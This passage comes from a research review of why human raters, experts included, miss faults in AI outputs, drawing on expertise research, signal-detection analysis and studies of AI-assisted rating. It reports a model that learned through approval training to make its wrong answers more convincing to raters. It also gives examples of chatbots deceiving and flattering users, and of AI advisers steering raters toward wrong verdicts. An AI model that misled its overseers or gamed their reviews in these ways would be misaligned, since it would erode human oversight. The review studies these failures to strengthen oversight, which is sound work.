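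Low reliability can't explain every null result. In one study, 86 programmers judged lines of test code, making only ten judgements each. If their true accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, their measured accuracy would have a reliability of about 0.3. The study would then have had about a 74% chance of finding a significant result if the true correlation between experience and accuracy were 0.5, but only a 33% chance if it were 0.3. Its null result is therefore evidence against a strong link, but very weak evidence against a moderate one.

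Researchers can check for attenuation by splitting the outputs into two halves and seeing how well people's scores on one half predict their scores on the other. This gives an estimate of the test's reliability, and dividing the observed correlation by the square root of that reliability gives an estimate of the true correlation. The division also magnifies sampling error, so the corrected estimate is still unreliable if the study is very small. If attenuation and range restriction fully explain a low correlation, it should rise as tests get longer and the pool of people gets more varied, so a correlation that stays near zero must have another cause.

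### Experts by reputation

Employers look at qualifications, years of work and colleagues' opinions, but seldom measure knowledge. These criteria may track a person's standing more closely than their performance.

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, compared experts' status with their performance in six workshops with 123 experts in fields such as public health, animal disease and weed ecology. After short introductions, participants privately scored themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well they would do on questions about the workshop's topic. Each then answered five to ten factual questions, such as ones asking for quantities or probabilities, whose answers the organisers knew. They then discussed their estimates as a group and answered again.

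The experts agreed closely about who would do well. People's scores for themselves correlated strongly with their peers' scores for them (0.68 to 0.94), even where most participants were strangers who had heard one another speak for about a minute. Peers gave higher scores to people with more years of experience (correlations of 0.49 to 0.84).

These scores were a poor guide to accuracy. Across the six workshops, the correlation between how highly people were ranked and how accurate they were ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 after it, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to find the accurate people is to test them.

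Reputation predicted performance slightly better than that overall. Averaged across the workshops, weighted by size, the correlation between the two is about 0.18 in both rounds, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.37. The tests also had only five to ten questions, and short tests tend to be less reliable, which lowers the measured correlation. If their reliability was 0.5, the underlying correlation would be about 0.25. Range restriction is a weaker explanation for the low correlation here, because each workshop mixed highly credentialed people with relative novices. Reputation was probably a weak guide in these groups, and an employer who relied on it would often have picked the wrong person.

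Peers may be better at judging each other's expertise when they have watched each other work. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes how firefighters come to see a captain as an expert. Colleagues, who have seen the outcomes, say that a fire would not have spread as far if that captain had been there. In some of the workshops, most participants knew one another professionally, and the results were much the same, but scientists can work together for years without seeing each other's estimates checked against the facts.

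Researchers could check whether reputation is the problem by testing the same raters' subject knowledge and seeing whether the scores predict $d'$ better than credentials do. The study of 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays suggests they would, because years of experience did not predict who gained from AI help, while skill measured without AI did predict accuracy with it. If the test scores also fail to predict $d'$, reputation can't be the explanation.

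### Years of practice without feedback

Long experience produces real expertise in some professions but not in others. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about expertise because they had studied different kinds of task. Those who thought little of experts had mostly studied fields like clinical psychology, while those who admired them had mostly studied fields like physics. Kahneman and Klein summarise Shanteau's review as finding expertise in livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, among others, but poor performance in experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts.

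Kahneman and Klein explain the difference with two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what people can observe and what happens next. People must also be able to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can tell that a baby has an infection before the blood test is positive. Researchers who interviewed them closely found that they were using cues that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Long-range political forecasting meets neither condition, and in Philip Tetlock's study highly educated specialists did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

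People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was unusually good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands, he was spreading the disease.

Much rating work seems badly suited to learning. Someone who approves an answer for a training set seldom hears later that it was wrong. If a company pays raters for agreeing with each other, they get quick, clear feedback, but it teaches them to predict other raters. Experts may also rely on cues that used to work. A teacher may have learned that students who use technical terms fluently tend to understand them, but a language model can use the terms fluently in a wrong answer. Shanteau lists stable material among the conditions that favour expertise, but developers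 keep replacing their models, so a rater who has learned one model's habits may have to start again with the next.

Blaming a lack of valid cues whenever experts do badly risks being circular. A fairer test is whether anyone, or any formula, does better with the same information. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared professionals' predictions, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, with those of statistical formulas. The formulas were clearly better in 63 studies, the professionals in 8, and there was no difference in 65. So in many of these fields, experienced people were not making full use of weak but usable cues.

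Advanced programmers missed 43% of the silent defects, even though programmers find out within seconds whether their code runs. This is consistent with the theory, because they get slow feedback, or none, on defects like these. The theory is also about intuition, so it applies less to a rater who works out the right test and runs it.

If poor feedback is the explanation, years of experience should predict $d'$ only in jobs where people quickly find out about their mistakes, even among people with the same training. None of the studies of AI outputs made that comparison.

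### Knowing the answer but not using it

Most people asked how many of each animal Moses took onto the ark say two, although they know the ark was Noah's. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* reports, in a review of earlier work, that people in the first experiment gave the expected wrong answer to 52.3% of such questions, even though they had the relevant knowledge and the researchers had warned them that some questions might be distorted. When the researchers moved the wrong name to the start of a sentence and asked whether the sentence was true or false, the figure was still 26.5%.

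Experts make this mistake in their own subject. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, asked graduate students in biology and history to watch for errors while answering questions from both fields. One question was "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (They were searching for gold.) The students fell for fewer errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat those errors later. But they still missed some, even when the wrong word was bold and underlined. In an example from The Conversation, some biology graduate students will try to answer a question that says water contains "two atoms of helium" and asks how many atoms of oxygen it has.

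The students are very unlikely to have skipped an underlined word, so Cantor and Marsh conclude that people often judge truth by a shortcut, such as whether a statement seems about right, without retrieving what they know. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (Beucler, 2025) links the illusion to how closely the wrong word is related in meaning to the right one. This is worrying for people who check AI outputs, because a language model's factual mistakes are often close to the truth, such as naming the wrong drug from the right family.

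People also use their knowledge inconsistently. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg then fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements, to capture how much weight that clinician gave to each part of the test. On new patients, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on, because the clinicians didn't apply their own approach the same way each time.

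#### The gorilla in the lung scan

In the best-known experiment on specialists who overlook the obvious, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the radiologists missed it. Eye-tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it, and *Error and discrepancy in radiology* adds that they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) review the experiment and similar work in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*.

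All 25 people without medical training also missed the gorilla, though the experiment is often described as an example of experts' blindness. Only four people noticed it, all of them radiologists, which is too few to show whether expertise helps or hurts. Knowledge of radiology also didn't help in recognising the gorilla, because a gorilla isn't a medical finding.

Two other studies are closer to the rater's situation. In one, 50 radiologists looked for lung nodules in a series of scans. The last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three radiologists failed to report the mass and 15 failed to report the lymph nodes. Neither years of experience nor the number of chest scans they read each week predicted who noticed. In the other study, neuroradiologists read MRI scans of 60 patients with known lesions. In routine reading, they missed lesions in 21 of the patients.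 Two different radiologists, told to look for that type of lesion, found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients. The comparison isn't perfect because the readers were different, but the instruction can hardly have taught anyone to recognise a lesion.

Expertise can even make people less likely to notice something unexpected. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, asked 40 professional fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to decide whether pairs of prints matched, and hid a gorilla in the final pair. For half of each group, the gorilla was small and near the edge of the print, and six of 20 analysts and four of 20 novices saw it. For the other half, it covered most of the print and looked like thickened ridges. Nine of 20 novices saw this larger gorilla, but only two of 20 analysts did, although the analysts looked for about twice as long. The analysts were still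 far better at matching prints, with 93% of their decisions correct against 69% for the novices. They have learned to ignore uneven pressure and excess ink, and they seem to have ignored the larger gorilla in the same way.

That result is fragile. The difference was significant when Robson and Tangen included people who mentioned the gorilla only after follow-up questions, but not when they counted only those who mentioned it during the task. The analysts were also about twenty years older on average. Still, the result fits an account in which experts have learned where to look and what to disregard, which helps if the fault is where they have learned to look. In a simulated traffic stop that Hults and colleagues describe, about 33% of experienced police officers failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58% of trainees.

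People who check AI outputs know there may be mistakes, whereas a radiologist has no reason to expect a gorilla in a scan. But a doctor checking doses may still not expect a made-up quotation. Hults and colleagues suggest that noticing truly unexpected things may not be a stable ability, since a meta-analysis of 38 articles found little sign that people with better attention or working memory did it more often. If so, employers can't select raters for it, and would do better to tell them in advance what kind of fault to look for, or to add a second reader who is looking for something else.

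A researcher can easily tell whether a rater accepted a fault because they lacked the relevant knowledge or because they didn't use it. After the rating task, the researcher asks each rater a direct question about every fault they accepted, such as who took the animals onto the ark. A correct answer shows that the rater had the knowledge. Experimenters have done this with the Moses questions for decades, and it would add only a few minutes to a study of AI outputs.

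### Feeling like an expert

A specialist who reads an AI answer that cites an invented syndrome may vaguely feel they have seen it before. Someone outside the field has no such feeling and may be more likely to look the syndrome up. In this way, seeing oneself as an expert could make a person more willing to accept claims without making them better at telling true ones from false.

Psychologists test for this tendency by asking people to rate how familiar they are with a list of items, some of which don't exist. *The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) presents this test as a measure of self-enhancement that is independent of ability. The Paulhus Lab uses signal detection formulas to score knowledge, which is how well someone separates real items from invented ones, and bias, which is how readily they claim to know items of either kind.

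Suppose one person claims to know 69% of the real items on a questionnaire and 7% of the invented ones, and another claims to know 93% and 31%. If claiming to know an item counts as accepting it, both have a $d'$ of 1.97, but $c$ is −0.49 for the first person and +0.49 for the second. They are equally knowledgeable, but the second would look much better informed if the questionnaire contained only real items.

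In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning used invented items to study people who consider themselves knowledgeable. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, a hundred participants rated their knowledge of personal finance and of 15 financial terms, three of which were invented ("pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit"). The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. In another experiment, warning people that some terms were fictitious did not remove the pattern.

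A final experiment tested whether feeling expert causes people to claim knowledge they can't have. Atir and colleagues gave some people an easy geography quiz, which made them feel knowledgeable, and gave others a hard quiz or none. Those who took the easy quiz were more likely to say they knew places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. A quiz on famous cities can't have reduced anyone's knowledge of geography, so feeling knowledgeable seems to have caused the extra false claims.

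Actual expertise, by contrast, makes people less likely to overclaim. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, combined 17 of their own studies and found that people who knew more about a topic claimed to know fewer invented terms in it. Experts in medicine and developmental psychology also overclaimed less than novices. The effect was modest but strongest among people who saw themselves as experts, who are the most prone to overclaim. A specialist usually has both the knowledge that reduces overclaiming and the self-image that increases it.

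Critics doubt that the test measures self-enhancement. *Does the Over-Claiming Questionnaire measure over-claiming?* (2016) reports that, in a large community sample, bias scores were unrelated to how far people overrated themselves on other measures but were consistently related to careless responding. This is a serious problem for using the bias score to screen raters for vanity, but less of a problem for the geography experiment, because random assignment should have put about as many careless people in each group.

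Memory research provides a cleaner case of expertise moving a threshold. *The Not-So-Dark Side of Expertise* describes an experiment in which experts tried to remember which logos they had just studied. When the logos came from their own field, they were more likely to say they had studied them, whether or not they had, and were no better at telling studied logos from unstudied ones. They knew all the logos from ordinary life, and couldn't tell whether a logo felt familiar for that reason or because they had just studied it. With photographs they had never seen before the experiment, the experts were better at telling studied from unstudied ones in their own field.

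None of these experiments asked people to approve or reject an AI output, and the nearest evidence from AI studies counts against this explanation. In the mammography experiment, the most experienced radiologists corrected more of the wrong suggestions without overriding more of the right ones, as you would expect if they were better at telling the two apart. In the word-puzzle study, people who knew more about the task had a higher $d'$ but the same threshold as everyone else.

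If expertise did raise both discrimination ($d'$) and the threshold for rejecting an output ($c$), many studies would miss the benefit. A novice with a $d'$ of 1.0 and a $c$ of 0.2 would catch 62% of the bad outputs, and so would an expert with a $d'$ of 1.5 and a $c$ of 0.45. But the novice would reject 24% of the good outputs and the expert only 12%, so a study that counted only catches would find that expertise made no difference. To test the explanation, researchers would have to ask raters to rate their own expertise, test what they know, and estimate $d'$ and $c$ separately. If the explanation is right, self-rated expertise should go with a higher $c$, and tested knowledge with a higher $d'$.

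### Faults outside the expert's field

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he was right to wait a day before calling a doctor about chest pain. The reply praises his calm and correctly lists the causes of chest pain. A cardiologist who checks the list will find no errors, because the fault is that the chatbot flattered the man instead of telling him that waiting was dangerous.

Experts are often good at some parts of their jobs and poor at others, and outsiders can't see which. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists for this reason. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. Auditors who are reliable on accounts receivable may be much less reliable at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A financial analyst may be able to tell whether a company will do well but not whether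 its shares are cheap.

Of the two psychologists, Klein emphasises experts who tend to know their limits and can recognise that a case is strange and needs a closer look. Kahneman is more interested in professionals who use their knowledge for a purpose it doesn't suit and stay confident because feedback on their failures is slow and ambiguous. A doctor who rates a chatbot's bedside manner could be either kind of expert.

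A test that mixes different kinds of faults would hide even a large advantage that experts had in their own field. Suppose a doctor catches 80% of medical errors and a layperson 40%, while both catch half of all other faults, such as flattery and evasion. If a quarter of the faults in the test are medical errors, the doctor catches 57.5% overall and the layperson 47.5%. The doctor's advantage shrinks from 40 percentage points on medical errors to 10 overall, which a small study would probably miss.

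Expertise can still help a rater spot faults that seem to be about manner, such as evasion. To see that a reply has dodged the question, a rater may need to know that a clear answer exists. When a chatbot says that the right dose "depends on many factors", a pharmacist can tell whether that is honest caution or an excuse. Flattery is easier for a layperson to see, but someone who doesn't know that it is dangerous to wait with chest pain may take a chatbot's praise for waiting at face value.

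Cantor and Marsh's experiment has the right design for testing this. The biologists did better on biology errors and the historians on history errors, so neither group was simply more careful or more intelligent. A study of AI outputs could compare doctors and lawyers in the same way, add flattering and evasive replies that contain no medical or legal errors, and report how often each group catches each kind of fault. The groups should differ on medical and legal errors but not on flattery.

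### Would any of these make expertise useless?

A lack of valid cues comes closest to explaining why expertise might not help. If nothing in a research proposal indicates whether the idea will work, a professor can't judge it any better than a student can, and more years of practice will only make the professor more confident. If valid cues exist but feedback doesn't, years of work may add little, though someone who already knows the cues could still teach them. Both problems come from the task, and the same professor may be an excellent judge of whether the proposal repeats earlier work. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus among researchers that expertise in decisions is real but emerges only under particular conditions.

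Attenuation and range restriction, by contrast, are not evidence against using experts, because they can make expertise look like a weak predictor even when knowledge matters a great deal. A company that relies on reputation or self-image may hire the wrong people, because both are bad measures of expertise, but that is no reason to stop looking for people who know the subject.

A good study will correctly find that experts catch fewer faults than one would hope when they don't use what they know or when the faults lie outside their field. Their knowledge is still valuable, and a company can get more out of it by telling raters what to look for. The company can use people with other knowledge to catch the remaining faults.

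Even a convincing finding that expertise doesn't predict which specialists catch bad AI behaviour would not justify replacing them with laypeople. If every doctor in a study knows enough to spot a dangerous dose, differences in their knowledge won't predict who spots it, but people with no medical training could still miss it.

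## What makes raters accept bad outputs?

Raters may approve a bad output even when they know enough to recognise its fault. The fault may be harder to see, which lowers their discrimination ($d'$), or they may be readier to accept any output, which raises their threshold for rejecting one ($c$). Both changes reduce the share of bad outputs they catch (the hit rate), so the hit rate alone can't distinguish between them.

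Suppose rater A rejects 60% of bad outputs and 10% of good ones. A company then trains its model to write more confidently, and every output seems one standard deviation better to A. A now rejects only 23% of bad outputs and about 1% of good ones. A's $d'$ is still 1.53, but $c$ has risen from 0.51 to 1.51, so A could return to the original rates by being stricter.

Now suppose only the bad outputs seem better. A's hit rate again drops to 23%, but the false-alarm rate stays at 10%, so $d'$ falls to 0.53. A could get back to catching 60% of bad outputs by being stricter, but would then reject 39% of the good ones.

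### Help from an AI system

Developers increasingly give raters an AI assistant because outputs are getting longer and harder to check. Shi, Christ and colleagues tested two kinds of help in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026). They recruited 416 people through the online research site Prolific and collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some questions were about facts, and others were about whether a chatbot had been deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. A committee of three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's.

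In the first method, "Top-N", Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short argument. In the second, "iterative subtask delegation", Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

Help barely changed the committees' overall accuracy, which was 62.5% without it, 61.7% with Top-N and 64.5% with subtasks. But with help, they became much less accurate on questions the assisting model got wrong on its own, and more accurate on those it got right.

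If we treat the model's own answer as the output under review, a committee that is right when the model is wrong has scored a hit, and one that is wrong when the model is right has raised a false alarm. Shi and colleagues' figures then give:

| Condition | Right when the model is wrong | Wrong when the model is right | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 36.7% | 23.7% | 0.38 | +0.53 |
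| Top-N from Sonnet | 20.6% | 16.4% | 0.16 | +0.90 |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 36.2% | 22.4% | 0.41 | +0.56 |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 21.8% | 10.9% | 0.45 | +1.01 |

With both methods, committees moved towards the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, so their threshold for accepting it fell. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones hardly changed with subtasks but seems to have fallen with Top-N.

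These values of $d'$ are rough. The unaided committees never saw the model's answer, so they couldn't accept or reject it. A committee could also disagree with a wrong answer but choose another wrong one, which doesn't count as a hit here. Bad advice may also explain part of the fall with Top-N. On two of the datasets, Sonnet could search the web when it worked alone but not when it advised raters. On one of these, a set of factual questions called FACTS, committee accuracy fell by 26.3 percentage points with Top-N.

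Showing raters several candidate answers did little to protect them when the one Sonnet ranked highest was wrong. The raters couldn't see Sonnet's ranking. But when its top answer was wrong and another candidate was right, only 11% of those who picked a listed answer chose the right one on the deception questions, and 16% did so on a dataset about which of two replies a user preferred. Sonnet's arguments may have revealed which answer it ranked highest, or the raters may have found the same wrong answer attractive for the same reasons.

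In one example, a chatbot assumed a user was male when it told them that an eating disorder was "statistically less likely" for their demographic. When the user asked what it knew about their gender, the chatbot replied that it had no such information. All three unaided raters correctly called this deceptive. Raters assisted by Top-N saw the argument that the chatbot had been truthful because it didn't know the user's gender, and the correct argument that its earlier answer had implied one. Two of the three assisted raters chose the argument that it had been truthful.

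Subtasks could also steer raters. On one dataset, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtask answers, so raters were mostly reviewing its work. When comparing two replies, Gemini might fill in several subtask answers that all favoured the same one. These would look to the rater like a careful analysis, even though they repeated a single opinion.

A human check is most useful when it catches what the model misses. Unaided committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all questions, compared with about 7.1% with Top-N. A company looking only at the raters' overall accuracy would hardly have noticed this loss.

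#### Which plans should a robot refuse?

The robot questions come closest to ordinary safety checking, because each plan was either safe or unsafe. Unaided committees refused 89.7% of the unsafe plans that spelled out each step, compared with 81.2% with Top-N and 84.9% with subtasks. Accuracy on safe plans rose, but Shi and colleagues do not give the figures, so readers can't calculate $d'$ exactly.

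Overall accuracy on the robot test questions allows a rough estimate. It was 84.7% without help, 82.6% with Top-N and 84.1% with subtasks. If half the plans were unsafe, and committees did equally well on all kinds of unsafe plan, they would have accepted about 80% of safe plans without help, 84% with Top-N and 83% with subtasks. That gives a $d'$ of 2.1 and a $c$ of −0.22 without help, 1.9 and +0.05 with Top-N, and 2.0 and −0.03 with subtasks.

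On these assumptions, help mostly moved the threshold. Unaided committees leaned towards refusing, and assisted ones were close to neutral. The small drop in $d'$ could easily be chance. It would almost disappear if 60% of the plans were unsafe, and would be about 0.3 with Top-N if only 40% were.

The new threshold might suit a robot that keeps refusing to make tea, but not one that might start a fire. The help also may not have caused the shift. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies, and they call their comparisons observational because they have no record of assigning people at random. Only 11 people answered the robot questions without help, compared with 21 with Top-N and 43 with subtasks, so a few unusually cautious people could account for much of the difference.

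Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment, which compared groups within a single study, also found that AI recommendations mainly moved the threshold. Shi and colleagues suggest giving raters evidence without the model's verdict, because earlier work on fact-checking found that people relied on the AI more appropriately that way.

### Outputs that persuade

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo generated outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity. They found that assertiveness distorted how people marked errors, and that people preferred more assertive outputs. Overall preference scores also gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistencies.

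Assertive wording can change the rater's threshold or $d'$, depending on which outputs have it. If all the outputs become more assertive, only the threshold changes. If half of the good outputs and half of the bad ones do, this irrelevant difference makes good and bad harder to tell apart. For rater A, an effect of one standard deviation on half the outputs would lower $d'$ from 1.53 to about 1.37. The worst case is a model that learns to be most convincing when it is wrong.

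The experiment by Wen and colleagues in 2024, in which further training on approval made a small model's wrong answers more convincing, looks like that worst case. In the programming half, raters approved 14.3 percentage points more programs after training and made 14.4 points more errors, although the programs were hardly more often correct. An extra approval of a wrong program adds to both figures, but an extra approval of a correct program adds to approvals and removes an error. If $w$ is the change in approvals of wrong programs and $r$ the change in approvals of correct ones, both as shares of all programs, then

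$$w + r = 14.3, \qquad w - r = 14.4.$$

So $w$ is about 14.4 and $r$ is about zero, which means almost all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. If raters had just become more lenient, they would have approved more of the correct programs too, so the training must have reduced their ability to tell correct programs from wrong ones.

The same calculation applies to the reading questions. With the reward model trained on general preferences, $w$ is 8.4 points and $r$ is 1.0. With the reward model trained for the task, $w$ is 10.8 and $r$ is −4.8, so raters approved more wrong answers and fewer right ones.

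Wen and colleagues report that the raters worked at least as hard after the model's training as before. They spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, and on the reading questions they used their full three minutes both times. Before training, the model often invented evidence that was irrelevant or made no sense, or started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

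#### Was the training realistic?

A later reply, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, argues that flaws in the setup produced much of this effect. They found that the original code cut the stories so short during training that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right, which left the model being trained with little to learn except persuasion.

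Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the two reward models used on the reading questions. They supplied the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that it was gaming the reward. When they went back to the shortened stories and kept the other changes, the model learned very little, but the gaming did not return. Some of the original effect may therefore have depended on the older model or on how it answered.

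Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. They mainly question how often standard training leads models to do so, which Wen and colleagues' experiment can't settle. But the experiment is still good evidence about raters, because people who were trying hard and could run the code became much worse at telling right programs from wrong ones when the wrong ones passed the tests these raters tended to write.

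### When faults are rare

People who search for something rare, such as a weapon in scanned luggage, miss a larger share of the targets than people who search for something common. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues described this low-prevalence effect in 2005. Searchers usually raise fewer false alarms as well, which suggests that they need stronger evidence before they report a target. They also tend to give up sooner when they haven't found anything. This is a separate problem, because they may never look at the target. A rater who stops reading a long report after two pages can't catch an invented reference on page five, however strict they are.

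Raising the threshold for flagging a fault is partly sensible, because the best threshold is higher when faults are rare. But it becomes an acceptance bias when missing a fault would do serious harm, as with an agent's command to delete a database.

Sometimes rarity has the opposite effect. In *Prevalence induced concept change*, Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. When blue dots became rarer, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. In later experiments, people became more likely to judge faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and research proposals as unethical when unethical proposals became rare. Judging research proposals this way resembles judging whether a chatbot's reply is harmful.

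Feedback helps to explain why the two effects differ. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) returned to the coloured dots in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. As *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025) summarises it, when targets were rare, people who were told after each answer whether they were right became less willing to call an ambiguous dot a target, while people without feedback became more willing. Both changes are shifts in the threshold for calling a dot a target. People learn from feedback how common the targets are, but without it they may judge each dot against the ones they have just seen.

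Feedback alone may also do more to change how readily raters accept outputs than to help them tell good outputs from bad. In two experiments with 518 people in total, *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* found that feedback after each answer reduced bias but did not improve people's ability to tell the options apart.

Raters seldom learn whether they were right, so the dot experiments suggest they should become stricter as models improve. Anthropic's coding study seems to show the reverse, because testers rejected the dangerous command less often late in a session than early on.

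A difference between the tasks might explain this. People can judge a dot at a glance, and the hard cases are dots of ambiguous colour. But they have to read a permission request, and the dangerous command was meant to be obvious to anyone who read it. The same person could show both effects. As a model improves, a rater might start objecting to replies that are slightly too cheerful while approving commands they have barely looked at.

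If so, a company could misread its statistics. Suppose raters flag 5% of replies as harmful every month for a year. The model may not have improved, or it may have improved while the raters' idea of "harmful" widened at the same pace. Mixing some of the first month's replies into the last month's batch would help tell the two cases apart, because the old replies haven't changed.

### Failing to notice one's own choice

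Wu (2026) found in *Aligning to Illusions* that raters can even lose track of which reply they preferred. Fifty people on Prolific compared pairs of AI replies, chose the better one, and then explained their choice on a new page. Four times per person, the new page showed the reply they had rejected, labelled as their choice. People noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

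Given two replies explaining why Lucifer is called the "morning star", one participant chose the reply about Venus and its association with the devil. The next page swapped in the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for being "specific and accurate". On average, explanations written after an unnoticed swap were as long as genuine ones and took as long to write, so a company can't treat a written reason as proof that the rater had a preference.

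Psychologists call this choice blindness and have found it with photographs of faces and with moral opinions. It differs from accepting a bad output, because people may have read both replies carefully, made a reasonable choice and then trusted the page over their memory. Some of the explanations fit the original choice better than the reply on the screen, so the people who gave them still remembered part of their choice. It also matters less that someone could defend either reply if the two were about equally good.

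The participants' rate of agreement with the dataset's existing labels is a simpler and better measure of discrimination in this study. They agreed on only 56.1% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. If all those labels were right, the participants' $d'$ would be about 0.2. But the labels are doubtful, since the dataset's researchers had agreed with its annotators only 63% of the time. Many pairs were probably close calls, which would also make a swap easier to miss.

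Wu also tested how wrong labels affect a reward model by reversing some labels before training. With 10% reversed, the smaller of two reward models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy. But the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected replies fell faster, so a developer who watched only accuracy could easily miss the damage. The gap halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, compared with about 33% for the larger model.

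The effect of wrong labels depended as much on which labels were wrong as on how many. When Wu reversed the labels on the closest 30% of pairs, the smaller model changed 40% of its preferences, compared with 23% when the reversed labels were on the clearest pairs. This is a problem if tired or careless raters make most of their mistakes on close pairs. People missed 91% of the swaps, but ordinary labelling software records the choice the rater actually made, so we can't infer from that figure what share of labels is wrong.

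Inattention when choosing is a separate problem. As with the tired rater B, it can be mistaken for both a lower $d'$ and a higher $c$.

### Extra work, bonuses and liking for AI

Rejecting an output often takes more effort than accepting it, because the rater has to explain or fix what is wrong. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in an experiment with 2,784 people. Participants saw ten tables from company reports, each paired with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions, and decided whether the figure was correct. They believed an AI system had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them by hand. The researchers scored participants on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

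Half the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. They caught fewer wrong figures than the others, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Accuracy was 68% in this group and 66% in the other. The extra work therefore made people less willing to reject figures, but there is no sign that it made them worse at telling wrong figures from correct ones. Beck and colleagues recommend having some people judge the figures and others correct them, so that rejecting a figure creates no extra work for the judge.

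Half the participants learned beforehand that the most accurate tenth would receive an extra £0.75, but they were not meaningfully more accurate than the rest. The bonus was small, and most people could expect not to win it. A larger one might not have helped either, because participants may have lacked knowledge of the reporting rules rather than effort. They caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of those rules.

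Participants differed most clearly by their attitudes to AI. Beck and colleagues had surveyed some of them a week before the task, so that the questions would not influence it. People with more favourable views of AI and automation accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. Sceptics corrected more figures, including ones that were already right.

Beck and colleagues conclude that sceptics detect errors more reliably. But sceptics may simply have had lower thresholds, which helped because four of the seven figures were wrong. With that proportion of bad outputs, rater B would be right 77% of the time and rater A 73%, although they have the same $d'$ and A does far better when bad outputs are rare.

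An employer who hired sceptics because of this study might therefore get people who reject more outputs, good and bad alike. That could still help if the existing staff accept too much, although asking them to be stricter would be cheaper. To tell whether sceptics also had a higher $d'$, we would need both their hit and false-alarm rates.

Attitudes were also hard to shift within the task. The first three AI figures were all obviously wrong for half the participants and all right for the rest, but this made no clear difference to how people judged the next seven.

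### Does an "AI" label change what people accept?

Beck and colleagues asked about attitudes to AI but told everyone that the figures came from an AI system. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos varied the stated source. They showed teachers identical student work with a score that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient, and told some that an AI system had given the score and others that a person had. The main measure was how far the teacher's own mark fell from the fair one.

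Monash University's *AI blind spot* reports that more than 1,300 teachers from Greece took part in the study. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that when the score was too harsh, the remaining gap was 22% larger if teachers believed the score came from an AI system. When the score was too lenient, the AI label made no statistically significant difference.

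Teachers therefore corrected the supposed AI too little, but only when its scores were harsh. General trust in AI doesn't explain this well, because it should have led teachers to correct lenient scores too little as well. But a significant result for harsh scores and a non-significant one for lenient scores don't prove that the two effects differ. Silicon Canals points out that each teacher marked one exercise, in a survey that typically took 7.2 minutes, so the study doesn't show what happens over a long day of marking.

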